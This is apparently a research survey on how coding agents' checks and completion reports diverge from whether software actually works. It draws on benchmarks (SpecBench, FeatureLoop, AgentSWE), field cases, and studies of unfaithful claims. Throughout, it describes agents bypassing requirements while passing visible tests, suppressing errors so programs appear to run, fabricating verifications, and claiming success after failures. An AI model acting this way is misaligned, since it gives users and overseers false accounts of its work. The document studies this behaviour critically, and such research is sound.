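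The kind of component may matter too. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs where the agent built a page, although the tests for it were just as visible. In the React original, the navigation code returns handlers that attach directly to the table's elements, whereas the selection and sorting code returns objects that hold data. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference made navigation harder to leave out, but they did not test this.

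These findings come from one task, two products and 18 runs. Ma and colleagues describe their result as evidence that the behaviour exists and leave open how common it is. They have released the agents' code, the audit program and the ablation results, so others can check the verdicts.

### Should the tests have used the library directly?

One objection is that the experiment tested the wrong thing. The task was to build a library, but the tests scored a page that the agent could write however it liked, so any agent that made the page work had done what the tests required.

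Ma and colleagues reply that a library of interface components can only be tested through an application, because nothing appears in the browser until an application displays it. They add that Fluent UI's developers test and document their components on demonstration pages, and that a competent engineer would know to make such a page use the library.

The reply explains why a page was needed, but not why the agent had to write it. The researchers wrote their own pages for the no-test runs, so someone else could have written this one. Writing the page in advance would have required a stricter task, however, because the description fixed the names and inputs of the visible components but left the internal design to the agent. As a result, most of the researchers' pages needed extra code, up to 382 lines, to connect them to a particular library.

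The objection therefore limits the conclusion but does not overturn it. Agents might well have delivered working libraries if the tests had called the library directly, since a page the agents wrote themselves would not have helped them pass. But the written request was explicit, and in seven runs the agents passed the tests without fully meeting it. Many real projects also have a detailed request and a test suite that checks only part of it.

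Ma and colleagues also claim more broadly that agents lack "validation self-awareness". They argue that a good engineer tries the product as its users would without being told to, and no agent did so in any of the 18 runs. Agents varied more in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), which records how often they ran a demonstration script for their own programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it in every trial, Haiku 4.5 in 80%, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini Flash in none. Running a demonstration would not have exposed the bypassed libraries, though, because the pages still worked.

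### Visible and held-out tests in larger experiments

Several benchmarks let agents work with one set of checks and then score them on another. The closest to Microsoft's experiment covers many more tasks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programs to build, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. They measure the difference:

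gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In one database task, an agent's program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

Agents of every kind came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though with a lot of scatter (R² = 0.21). Agents rarely exploited the visible tests deliberately; far more often, the parts of their programs did not work together.

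Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but their experiment does not rule out that part of it comes from the difficulty of the task and not from the agent's focus on the visible tests. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that had never seen those tests would probably have a gap too. *SpecBench* reports no results for such an agent, whereas Microsoft's experiment does.

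Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9 in a database task, but it grew by 25 in a C compiler task and barely changed for several other programs. The gap can also shrink without the software improving, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score while the held-out score stays the same.

*SpecBench* also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. Its developers had used an established suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed all of it. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that accepts two. The established suite contained only valid programs, so it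 had never checked this. About half of the held-out tests came from that suite, which probably raised the compiler's held-out score.

Even when an agent never sees the tests, its patch can pass them and still be wrong. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), one system wrote patches and another wrote tests for the same issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the initial patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33% of the patches that passed the generated tests failed the hidden ones. Nobody had revised these patches to pass the generated tests, so the failures reflect weak tests and weak patches, not an effort to fit the patches to the tests.

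Agents' own tests have the same weakness. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents add features to a program in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the program passed the hidden tests for the new feature only 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%, and the agents rarely noticed their earlier errors.

The largest gap between visible and held-out scores is in *AgentSWE*. The builder receives a full written requirement and two example cases for each agent it creates from scratch. Builds that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. These are a much wider check because they deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Supplying more examples or telling the builder to test its work changed the scores but left them low.

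Scientific software gives a less direct comparison. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) let agents run public tests while they repaired research code, then checked the repairs with private tests. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, fully solved fewer than half of the 119 tasks. Some of the failed repairs worked for the cases the agent had seen but did not apply the scientific principle to other cases.

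Two other studies provide contrary evidence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests in one codebase. Leaving the human-written tests from earlier requests in the code raised the results of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by four to five percentage points. These tests protected existing features and revealed names and conventions that later work relied on. Because the tests for the new request stayed hidden, the agents had little to gain by fitting their new code to the visible ones.

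*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small jobs. Each job had a hidden check and a shortcut that made the work look finished. Most configurations had no run, out of 12, in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done. The repositories were small and the instructions were one line long. In *SpecBench*, small programs also had the smallest gaps.

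## Do agents' checks and status signals reach what the user will run?

In Microsoft's experiment, the researchers supplied the tests. In everyday work, an agent often chooses its own final check, and the easiest thing to check may be a helper function or a small example rather than the software its user will open. FeatureLoop, a benchmark from October 2026, counts how often this happens in failed runs.

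In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models 61 tasks in 34 public repositories. Each task has two to eight stages, each building on the code from the one before. One task extends Excalidraw, a program for drawing diagrams. The user first asks for a menu that "grows" a selected shape. Next, the menu has to create a second shape joined to the first by an arrow, and then the arrow has to reroute when someone drags either shape. Three more stages add conversion between shapes, blur effects and clipping.

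### A stage passes only if everything still works

An agent could make the arrow reroute and, in the same edit, stop the menu from creating shapes. FeatureLoop therefore tests the whole program at every stage. If *W* is the code after the agent's latest edit and *i* is the current stage, then:

- *P*ᵢ(*W*) = 1 if *W* passes the tests for every requirement from stage 1 to stage *i*, and 0 otherwise.
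- *b*(*W*) = 1 if *W* still passes the tests of what the program did before the task began, and 0 otherwise.
- *C*ᵢ(*W*) = *b*(*W*) × *P*ᵢ(*W*)

A stage is correct only if *C*ᵢ(*W*) = 1, and the task succeeds only if the final code meets this standard for the last stage. The tests use the program's public commands, interfaces or pages, so they stay close to how a user would run it. AI agents wrote the tests and a reference solution in separate workspaces, without seeing each other's work, and human reviewers then checked both. This makes the tests less likely to depend on the details of one solution.

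Each model attempted each task under three workflows, for a total of 2,196 runs:

| How the user gives instructions | Runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 732 | 40.3% |
| One stage at a time | 732 | 51.6% |
| One stage at a time, with reports of failures | 732 | 64.1% |

In the third workflow, a language model simulates the user. When a test fails, it describes the problem as a user would see it, and the agent gets up to two chances to correct each stage. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, at 72.1%. The second and third workflows also gave agents more turns, so the improvement does not come from the instructions alone.

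### What the agents had checked

Feng and colleagues examined all 263 failed runs in the third workflow, comparing the requests, edits and commands with the final test results. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent either skipped a relevant check of the user path or tested a helper, a stub or some other substitute. In one run, the agent tested an internal merge routine while the live endpoint, the address where the service accepts requests, still behaved the old way. In other runs, agents tested a component that their own example had registered by hand instead of the one the program uses by default.

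The 75.3% is a share of failures, and the same 198 runs make up 27% of all runs in that workflow. The review did not cover the 791 failures in the other two workflows or any successful runs. Without successful runs for comparison, the figure can't show how often agents skip the user path and still succeed, or how many of the failures a better check would have prevented. Some association between skipping the user path and failing is inevitable, because an agent that had run the right check would often have seen the fault and had a chance to fix it.

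However, in 140 of the 263 runs, the agent knew about a problem and carried on without fixing it. The published counts also imply that the simulated user had sent each of the 263 agents at least one corrective message. Many agents were therefore checking a substitute for the software after the user had complained about the software itself.

Each failure also has a main cause, which describes what was wrong with the software:

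| Main cause | Failures, of 263 |
|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour or interface details | 70 |
| The program no longer builds, starts or runs | 69 |
| New code exists, but the user path does not use it | 57 |
| Parts of the program disagree about shared data | 39 |
| Other | 28 |

The third row, about a fifth of the failures, most closely matches the unused libraries in Microsoft's experiment. The second row is more surprising, because an agent could have found many of these faults by trying to start the program. In 65 of those 69 runs, the final code met none of the requirements.

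Other faults need a more exact check. GPT-6 Astra failed a task in Socket.IO, a library for live communication between browsers and servers, because it treated an object representing a worker process as the process's identifier. It still failed after two corrective messages. Eight of the other 11 models completed the task.

Even FeatureLoop's own tests may sometimes run the software differently from how a user would. In a task on 1Panel, a tool for managing servers, Qwen 3.8 Flash wrote an endpoint that relied on a validator created by the server's startup code. The endpoint failed when a request reached the router without that code having run. A user who launched the full server might never have seen this failure. The agent fixed it after one report, and the fix lasted until the end of the task.

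### Few corrections restore the whole program

That repair was unusual. Of 733 stages that failed after the agent's first response, only 113 (15.4%) became fully correct within two corrections, 95 after the first and 18 after the second. In 19 of the 91 cases where agents repaired a failed requirement, another requirement was still failing.

The 15.4% recovery rate depends heavily on nine TypeScript tasks. They accounted for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents recovered only 14 of those 354. Across all the other tasks, the recovery rate was 26%. The simulated user also mentioned at most two problems in each message, so an agent could fix everything reported and still fail the stage because of a problem it hadn't been told about.

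Features that worked at one stage also sometimes broke later. Feng and colleagues could recheck 642 passed requirements at a later stage, and 73 of them (11.4%) failed. None of GPT-6 Astra's 57 failed, while 13 of Grok 4.6's 46 did. In a task on the chat application NextChat, Grok repaired the first stage after a report, but while revising the second it introduced an error that stopped the program. It then added features for four more stages while the error remained, and finished with one of six requirements working.

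### 828 passing tests and an idle agent

FeatureLoop's reviewers had tests that identified which runs had failed, but in ordinary projects the failure may appear only when somebody tries the product. In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph describes such a case in SAM, an open-source platform that runs coding agents on its users' own cloud machines. Raph directs the project, and coding agents write most of its code.

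The feature was meant to let a user type a task into a chat box and leave. SAM would rent a machine, start Claude Code on it, pass on the task and show the results. The agents delivered the work in eight pull requests, each with tests and an automated code review. When Raph submitted the first real task, SAM created the machine and the workspace and marked the task as in progress. The logs showed no errors, but no messages appeared. After about half an hour, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first instruction.

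Two programs had to cooperate. TaskRunner coordinates the steps from SAM's servers, and the VM agent, an ordinary program despite its name, runs on the rented machine. The intended sequence was:

1. TaskRunner obtains a machine and creates a workspace.
2. TaskRunner asks the VM agent to create an agent session.
3. The VM agent records the session in memory.
4. The VM agent starts Claude Code and gives it the user's task.
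5. Claude Code does the work, and its messages appear in the chat.

Nobody had written step 4. The VM agent started Claude Code only when a browser connected to the agent, and the first instruction had to come from that browser. This suited SAM's older feature, in which a person opened a workspace and chatted, but the new feature had no browser. Going by Raph's description of the mechanism, opening the workspace probably started the process he found waiting there.

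No test covered the connection between TaskRunner and the VM agent. One set of tests correctly confirmed that TaskRunner moved through its steps, and another correctly confirmed that the VM agent recorded a session when it received a request. A test of the connection would have submitted a task and checked that Claude Code received it. The 828 tests in the title all belonged to the frontend, the part of SAM that runs in the browser, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped, just as in the missing-column case.

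The code's naming and documentation made the gap harder to see. The function that contacted the VM agent was named createAgentSessionOnNode, which suggests that it starts an agent. The specification required the user's task to become the first message in the session. SAM stored the task as the first message in the chat history, but nothing sent it to Claude Code. A design description listed the missing step, and the people and agents who used it thought it described working code. Each of the eight pull requests left it to some other part of the system to deliver the task.

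The repair took about 629 lines in 17 files. It added an endpoint that starts Claude Code and gives it the task. The endpoint replies with status code 202 ("accepted"), and the work continues in the background. A test that checked only for the 202 would still not show that Claude Code had done anything.

Raph argues that coding agents make this kind of failure more likely because they implement a specification without questioning its gaps and write many tests within each component. He concedes that the missing test was an ordinary integration test, which checks whether parts work together, and that programmers have known for decades that they need such tests. We can't tell from his account whether human developers would have noticed the gap, which was also in the older version of SAM.

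### Healthy, pushed and done

In SAM, the missing piece lay between two programs. A similar gap can exist between finished code and the place where someone will use it. This happened in three of the disputes from Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier, where the success signal was real but applied to a different version or destination from the one in the agent's report.

The agent that pushed its fix after the pull request had merged was repairing the workflow that publishes new releases. The fix was on the agent's branch but not on the main branch, because a merge includes only the commits that exist at that moment. Someone who believed the report would have wrongly expected the next release to use the fix.

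The health check behind the "deployed and healthy" report was also accurate, but it had checked the old process, which was still running and may have been serving users well. The new build had not started, so the report would have been the same even if that build was broken. The result included the commit that had been checked, which the agent could have compared with the commit it had just pushed.

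The agent needed several attempts to correct its push to the wrong repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts (edits that the system could not combine automatically). The agent looked up which branch the pull request followed and pushed to a branch of that name, but the pull request did not change because the branch it followed was in a different repository. The agent eventually connected to the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository), pushed the merged changes there, and confirmed that the pull request contained the new commit and had no conflicts. Its 225 passing tests could not reveal the mistake, since they would have given the same result wherever the agent sent the code.

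### What a health probe observes

A "healthy" status can also be about the right version and still say little about whether a feature works. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, shows why. It runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and checks on them with small automatic tests called probes. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds:

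| Probe | What it observes | When it runs | What happens if it keeps failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Whether the application has started | At startup, before the other two | Kubernetes stops the container and may restart it |
| Readiness | Whether the container can accept requests | Throughout the container's life | Kubernetes stops sending it requests |
| Liveness | Whether the application is stuck and needs a restart | Throughout the container's life | Kubernetes restarts the container |

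The developer decides what each probe does. It can run a command, which succeeds if the exit code is zero, or request a web page, which succeeds if the status code is from 200 to 399. It can also try to open a network connection, and Kubernetes counts the container as healthy even if the program accepts the connection and immediately closes it. Finally, it can request the program's own health status over gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs.

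These rules leave room for many false passes:

- Kubernetes judges a web response by its status code alone, so a page that reads "database unavailable" passes if it arrives with code 200.
- If the page redirects to a different host, Kubernetes does not follow the redirect. It records a warning and counts the probe as a success.
- A probe that uses an encrypted connection skips the check of the server's certificate. An expired certificate would stop most browsers but not the probe.
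- If the developer has not defined a probe, Kubernetes treats its result as a success.
- By default, Kubernetes runs a probe every 10 seconds and acts after three failures in a row, so a container can be broken for 20 to 30 seconds before its status changes.

A web probe also goes straight to the container's network address by default. A user's request usually passes through other equipment first, so a fault there affects the user but not the probe.

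Making every probe imitate a user would be a bad fix, because Kubernetes uses probes to decide whether to restart a container or send it requests. Its documentation warns that a badly designed liveness probe can cause containers to restart under heavy load, which leaves more work for the remaining ones. If a program depends on a database, the documentation suggests that the liveness probe should check only the program, while the readiness probe also checks that the database is available. Restarting the program would not repair the database. A simple, narrow probe can therefore be the right design, but an agent is wrong to cite its result as evidence that a new feature works.

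SAM's idle workspace could have passed all three kinds of probe, because the VM agent had started, was not stuck and could accept requests. The only problem was that the agent never received a request to start Claude Code. The old production process in the "deployed and healthy" case could also have passed, because none of the three probes checks which version is running unless a developer builds that in.

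### A monitor and a user can see different states

Engineers who run large systems call part of this problem gray failure. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) draw on their experience with cloud services to distinguish it from fail-stop failure, in which a component stops completely and monitoring detects it. In a gray failure, the component keeps running with a subtle fault, and these faults cause most of the major breakdowns they describe. They argue that a key feature of gray failure is differential observability, which means that the system's failure detectors may find nothing wrong while the applications that depend on the system are having problems.

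The difference often comes from where each observation is made. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a blog post on the paper, gives the example of a service whose probes run inside its data centre. The probes succeed, correctly showing that the service can be reached from inside, while users outside have spent an hour trying to get their requests through an overloaded firewall.

Two observers of the same machine can also disagree because their requests require different amounts of work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a machine that answers network pings and returns code 200 from its health page although one processor core is faulty or its memory is overloaded. A health page needs almost no computation, so it can respond normally while real requests become extremely slow. The paper also argues that better failure detectors cannot solve the problem, because no mechanism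 can bring every part of such a network into agreement within a fixed time. That is a serious difficulty for automatic monitoring, but a claim that software is finished usually requires much less than agreement across the whole network. One request along the user's route, made after the new version has started, would be better evidence than a health page.

The idea has since spread to software built around language models. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a system that runs language-model agents, uses it to describe cases in which the application and the observer see different things. Its failure classes include errors the software suppresses and operations it omits. The study included only silent failures, so it can't show what share of all failures are silent.

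Differential observability fits the firewall case exactly, because two observers are looking at one system at the same time and only one of them can see the fault. It fits SAM fairly well, although nothing there had degraded, because the connection had never existed. The "deployed and healthy" report is different, since the monitor had correctly described the old version and the agent applied its result to the new one. Adding more monitors would help with the firewall, but checking which commit the existing monitor had tested would have been enough to catch the error in the production report.

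Huang and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what different components treat as a failure. A coding agent can do this by checking what the user sees, although that can also be misleading. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in 2025 and found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that a program would appear to run. In a journal application, a button was supposed to summarize the day's entry using AI. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request to the AI service failed, and the program displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day". An agent that clicked the button and saw this summary would have wrongly concluded that the feature worked, unless it compared the summary with the entry.

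## How often do agents' completion reports claim more than was established?

Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had chosen to make public. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the agent's evidence. An agent that has checked only a helper function can still write an accurate report if it tells the user that this is all it checked.

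### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues call a claim about an agent's work unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it. Before measuring how common such claims are, they collected examples. They started from 1,221 cases of inaccurate reporting identified by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and kept those in which a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They compared each claim with the records of the session and could classify 339:

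| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent promises that a plugin will start, but has started it only with a mock |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | An agent reports 14 pending to-do files when the directory holds 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | An agent blames one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others |
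| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent edits a list on the settings page and credits the edit to a different part of the interface |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims fit more than one category. The health check of an older commit, for example, falls under misattributed evidence.

Overstated success takes three forms. In one, which accounts for 110 claims, the agent said the work was complete when part of it was missing. These claims include the reports about the dropdown menus and the push to the wrong repository, both described earlier.

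In 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that its code did not handle. One agent had to give a database's tables the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the program had newly created, rebuilt or recovered them. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's primary or foreign key was already composite (made up of several columns), the code returned before the step that ensured the indexes existed. Such a table would therefore never get any indexes it was missing, and the two tests gave no evidence about this case.

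An early return also made a filter fail in another session. The agent wrote the filter to keep the main branch's sessions out of a list, and the recorded tests passed. But under one condition, the program returned before looking up which sessions belonged to the main branch, so the filter removed nothing.

In the remaining form, which accounts for 56 claims, an agent presents an intermediate result as proof that something works. For example, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and tested the plugin's startup outside OpenCode, with a mock client instead of the real services. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the result, mentioned the mock, and added that startup inside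 OpenCode still needed checking.

An agent can also mistake making an edit for proof that the edit works. When a server returned errors about missing database tables, an agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and told the user that this "ensures tables exist". The routine split its SQL commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so it created no tables, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

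### Why admitted mistakes cannot give a rate

Since the collection contains only claims that agents admitted were wrong, it can't show how often agents overstate their work. This selection may also distort the shares of the four categories. For example, anyone who starts a broken plugin will notice that it hangs, but a user may never question a wrong explanation of why the audio was silent.

To estimate a rate, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, regardless of whether anybody had complained, and took one complete report from each session that had one. They removed reports that were not about work or that they could not classify as being about work, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the records that came before it, and another verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if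 it asserted something identifiable that the records did not establish. A missing test alone was not enough.

| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| None identified | 273 | 62.76% |
| One | 62 | 14.25% |
| Two | 43 | 9.89% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.10% |

A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is about what the 37% represents. It covers every kind of unfaithful claim, so a report with one wrong file count is among the 162 even if the software works. The share of reports that overstated completion could be well below that. On the other hand, some claims remained unresolved because evidence was missing, and a report whose only doubtful claims were unresolved counts as having no unfaithful claims.

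Individual claims were unfaithful less often than whole reports, because a report makes many claims and counts as unfaithful if any one of them is. Yang and colleagues could determine whether 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports were faithful. Their accuracy figures for an automatic detector imply that about 480 of these claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful.

The sessions come from developers who opted into public logging, and sessions whose output the developer abandoned may be missing. Only one report was taken from each session, so a report in a long session was less likely to be selected than the only report in a short one. Yang and colleagues therefore present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat or for all coding agents.

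### What happens after a user objects

When users had challenged a claim, Yang and colleagues also measured how long the problem continued to receive attention in the conversation. The average was 4.3 user turns and 12.7 minutes. A few long disputes raise both averages. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, while a tenth of the cases lasted more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover the agent's responses and the commands it ran, but not the time between the agent's output and the user's next message. They therefore leave out most of the time users spent reading, thinking and trying the software themselves. They also include time the agent spent finishing the job. After the push to the wrong repository, for instance, the agent still had to deliver the changes to the right one, which it would have had to do even if its first report had been honest. The averages therefore measure the time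 taken to deal with the problem and don't isolate the time added by the false claim.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the messages in these conversations, compared with 17.90% in a random selection from other sessions. Excluding the first objections, the figure was still 30.71%. A language model labelled the emotion in each message, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Some of the dissatisfaction was surely about broken software rather than inaccurate reporting, and the comparison can't separate the two.

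### Other studies, other denominators

Four other studies measure something close to this. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions for problems that users had raised. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much information about the work agents left out of their reports. *AgentSWE* checks builders' final reports against their own records. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' signals of completion with actual outcomes on the benchmarks tau2-bench and AppWorld.

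| Study | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Cases of inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 problems that users raised | 22.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Correct answers from the full record, minus correct answers from the reports | 4,799 questions about 37 tasks | 40.7 points |
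| *AgentSWE* | Final reports that the record contradicts | 61 final reports | 9 reports (14.8%) |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Failures in which the agent claimed success | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failures in which the agent recorded success | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 75.8% |

An average of these figures would be meaningless because some are shares of failed runs, while others are shares of reports, questions about reports, or user complaints. The studies also set different standards. For example, *AgentSWE* requires a contradiction, while Yang and colleagues also count claims that merely go beyond the evidence.

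### Problems that users raised

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each session and record each point where a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In a second pass, the same model discarded nearly half of these records as unsupported. Human experts then checked 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93%.

Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58% of the remaining problems, or about 3,640. Even if each had occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would have contained one. That is about half the share of reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. The share is probably lower partly because users do not notice or object to every false claim. But the two studies also differ in their sessions and definitions, so the difference does not measure how many false claims users miss. The studies are also not independent,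 because the 339 classified claims came from cases that Tang and colleagues had identified.

The share of problems that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this does not show that agents misreported more often. Total problems per user message fell over the same period, so the share could have risen even if inaccurate self-reports did not become more frequent. The rise was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately.

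Among problems of all kinds that were visibly resolved, agents found and fixed only 3% on their own, while 91% required an objection from the user.

### True reports that leave things out

A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. In one session that Xu and colleagues examined, an agent working on Django discovered that, with certain custom user models, its change could cause a server error instead of a normal logout when someone changed a password and then visited the site on another device. The agent's reports never explained this, so a supervisor who relied on them would not have known to ask about it.

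Xu and colleagues measured such omissions at four points in each of 37 sessions. A model extracted facts from the full record, such as failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks, and turned them into questions. A model then answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the user's instructions and the agent's reports alone, and 92.7% from the full record. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked, so users could have obtained the information if they had known what to ask.

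The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 sessions in which hidden tests confirmed the repair. Passing those tests therefore did not mean that the agent had reported the remaining risks or what it had tried.

A report is supposed to leave most things out, since one that answered every question would be as long as the log. But when Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that would matter to a supervisor, the gap was still 36.1 points on the questions both picked. This suggests that the reports leave out more than minor details, although no human supervisor chose the questions. Length also seems to matter, because when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at the same length, the score rose by only about eight points.

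More than half of the missing information concerned events that the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding the evidence about an event helped readers answer questions about it, but adding only a mention of the event did not. For example, a user who reads that an agent "ran a test with a fake client" may still not know which parts of the real program the test left out.

### Reports that match a poor record

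The records in *AgentSWE* contradicted nine reports. Six, already mentioned, were among the 42 from builders that started from scratch, and three were among the 19 from tasks that required improving an agent. All nine claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. AI agents labelled the failures, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

Nine out of 61 is a small share, given that the agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the held-out cases. But a builder can pass its two example cases and accurately report that it passed them, even if the delivered agent fails everywhere else. Comparing the report with the builder's own record catches claims that the builder had reason to know were wrong, but not failures it never observed.

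The delivered agents also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 runs where a builder successfully delivered changes to an existing agent, the modified agent later reported outcomes that its own logs or saved data contradicted. One agent that had to produce five kinds of documentation left four of them empty in every held-out case and still declared its run complete.

### How often is a claim of success false?

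Advani counted how many failed runs ended in a claim of success. The runs came from tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and a program checks whether the final state is the one the task requires. Advani searched the closing messages for phrases that announce a completed action or admit a failure. Of the 1,730 failed runs, agents announced success in 616 and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753. The closing messages in the other 361 were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with the search 91.5% of the time.

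This rate answers a different question from the one a user has. The user sees the claim first and wants to know whether it is false. Another 8,146 runs succeeded, and if all of those also ended with a claim of success, then:

- share of failures that end in a claim of success = 616 / 1,730 = 35.6%
- share of claims of success that are false = 616 / (616 + 8,146) = 7.0%

The second share depends on how often the agent fails. A weaker agent could claim success after the same 35.6% of its failures and still make many more false claims, because it failed more often.

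The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without any check that it had. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks allowed such a check.

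AppWorld's agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The 75.8% is high partly because of which runs it covers. Advani left out 3,120 runs that stopped without recording a status, as well as two agent designs that recorded success every time they finished. The models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are also much older than those tested on tau2-bench. Neither benchmark involves developing software, so both provide only indirect evidence about reports on coding work.

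### A developer's own measure

Developers test for false reports before they release a model. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it named honesty among the most prominent improvements and acknowledged that AI models sometimes jump to conclusions. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers a wide range of tests, but some of the evidence about its honesty is anecdotal. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on the card, lists one case in which Claude claimed to be looking after pull requests when it was not, and another in which it fabricated a verification.

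Anthropic also measures how often a model leaves failures out of its summary of a coding session. The model receives a pre-written record of a session containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that did not pass or unimplemented features. It then summarises the work in response to an open-ended request. Opus 4.8 reportedly did not disclose the failures 3.7% of the time.

That is far below the 37% from real sessions, but the two figures are compatible. In Anthropic's test, the record already contains the evidence of failure, and the agent only has to mention it to summarise the work honestly. The agent that tested the OpenCode plugin had no failure to disclose when it wrote its report, because its only test had passed. To avoid giving false assurance, it had to recognise that the test did not cover the real services.

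## How can a check be made to observe the claimed outcome?

The agent that tested the OpenCode plugin started from a result it could easily get, then claimed more than that result showed. It is safer to start from the claim and ask which results would be different if the claim were false. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a short advice page, treats a task as finished once the test suite and linter (a program that flags suspicious code) have run without errors, and omits this step.

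Working back from the claim takes seven steps:

1. Write the claim with its object, version, conditions and time.
2. List the states that must hold for the claim to be true.
3. Choose a signal for each state and read it from the system that owns that state.
4. Clear any earlier evidence that could satisfy the check.
5. Run the check on the version that users will get.
6. Break the behaviour on purpose and confirm that the check fails.
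7. Widen the check to cover what it missed, or narrow the claim to what it observed.

These steps are mostly ordinary testing practice, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

### A constructed example: "password reset works in production"

Suppose an online shop lets customers reset a forgotten password by email. Customers with a plus sign in their email address, such as ana+shop@example.com, complain that the link opens a page reading "No such account". The shop copies the email address into the link unchanged, but a plus sign in that part of a URL stands for a space, so the server looks for "ana shop@example.com" and finds no account. A coding agent corrects the link, passes the tests, deploys the change and reports that password reset works in production.

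That claim includes no software version, conditions or time, so it seems to cover every customer from now on. A checkable claim would be "At 14:05 on 6 October, a customer with a plus sign in her email address replaced her password through an emailed link on the production site, which was running commit 7c1e. Afterwards, only the new password opened her account."

For this to be true, the site must answer the request, create a message and get it to the customer. The link must let her set a password that works, the old password must stop working, and the servers must be running commit 7c1e. Each of these states has its own signal:

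| Signal | Where to read it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
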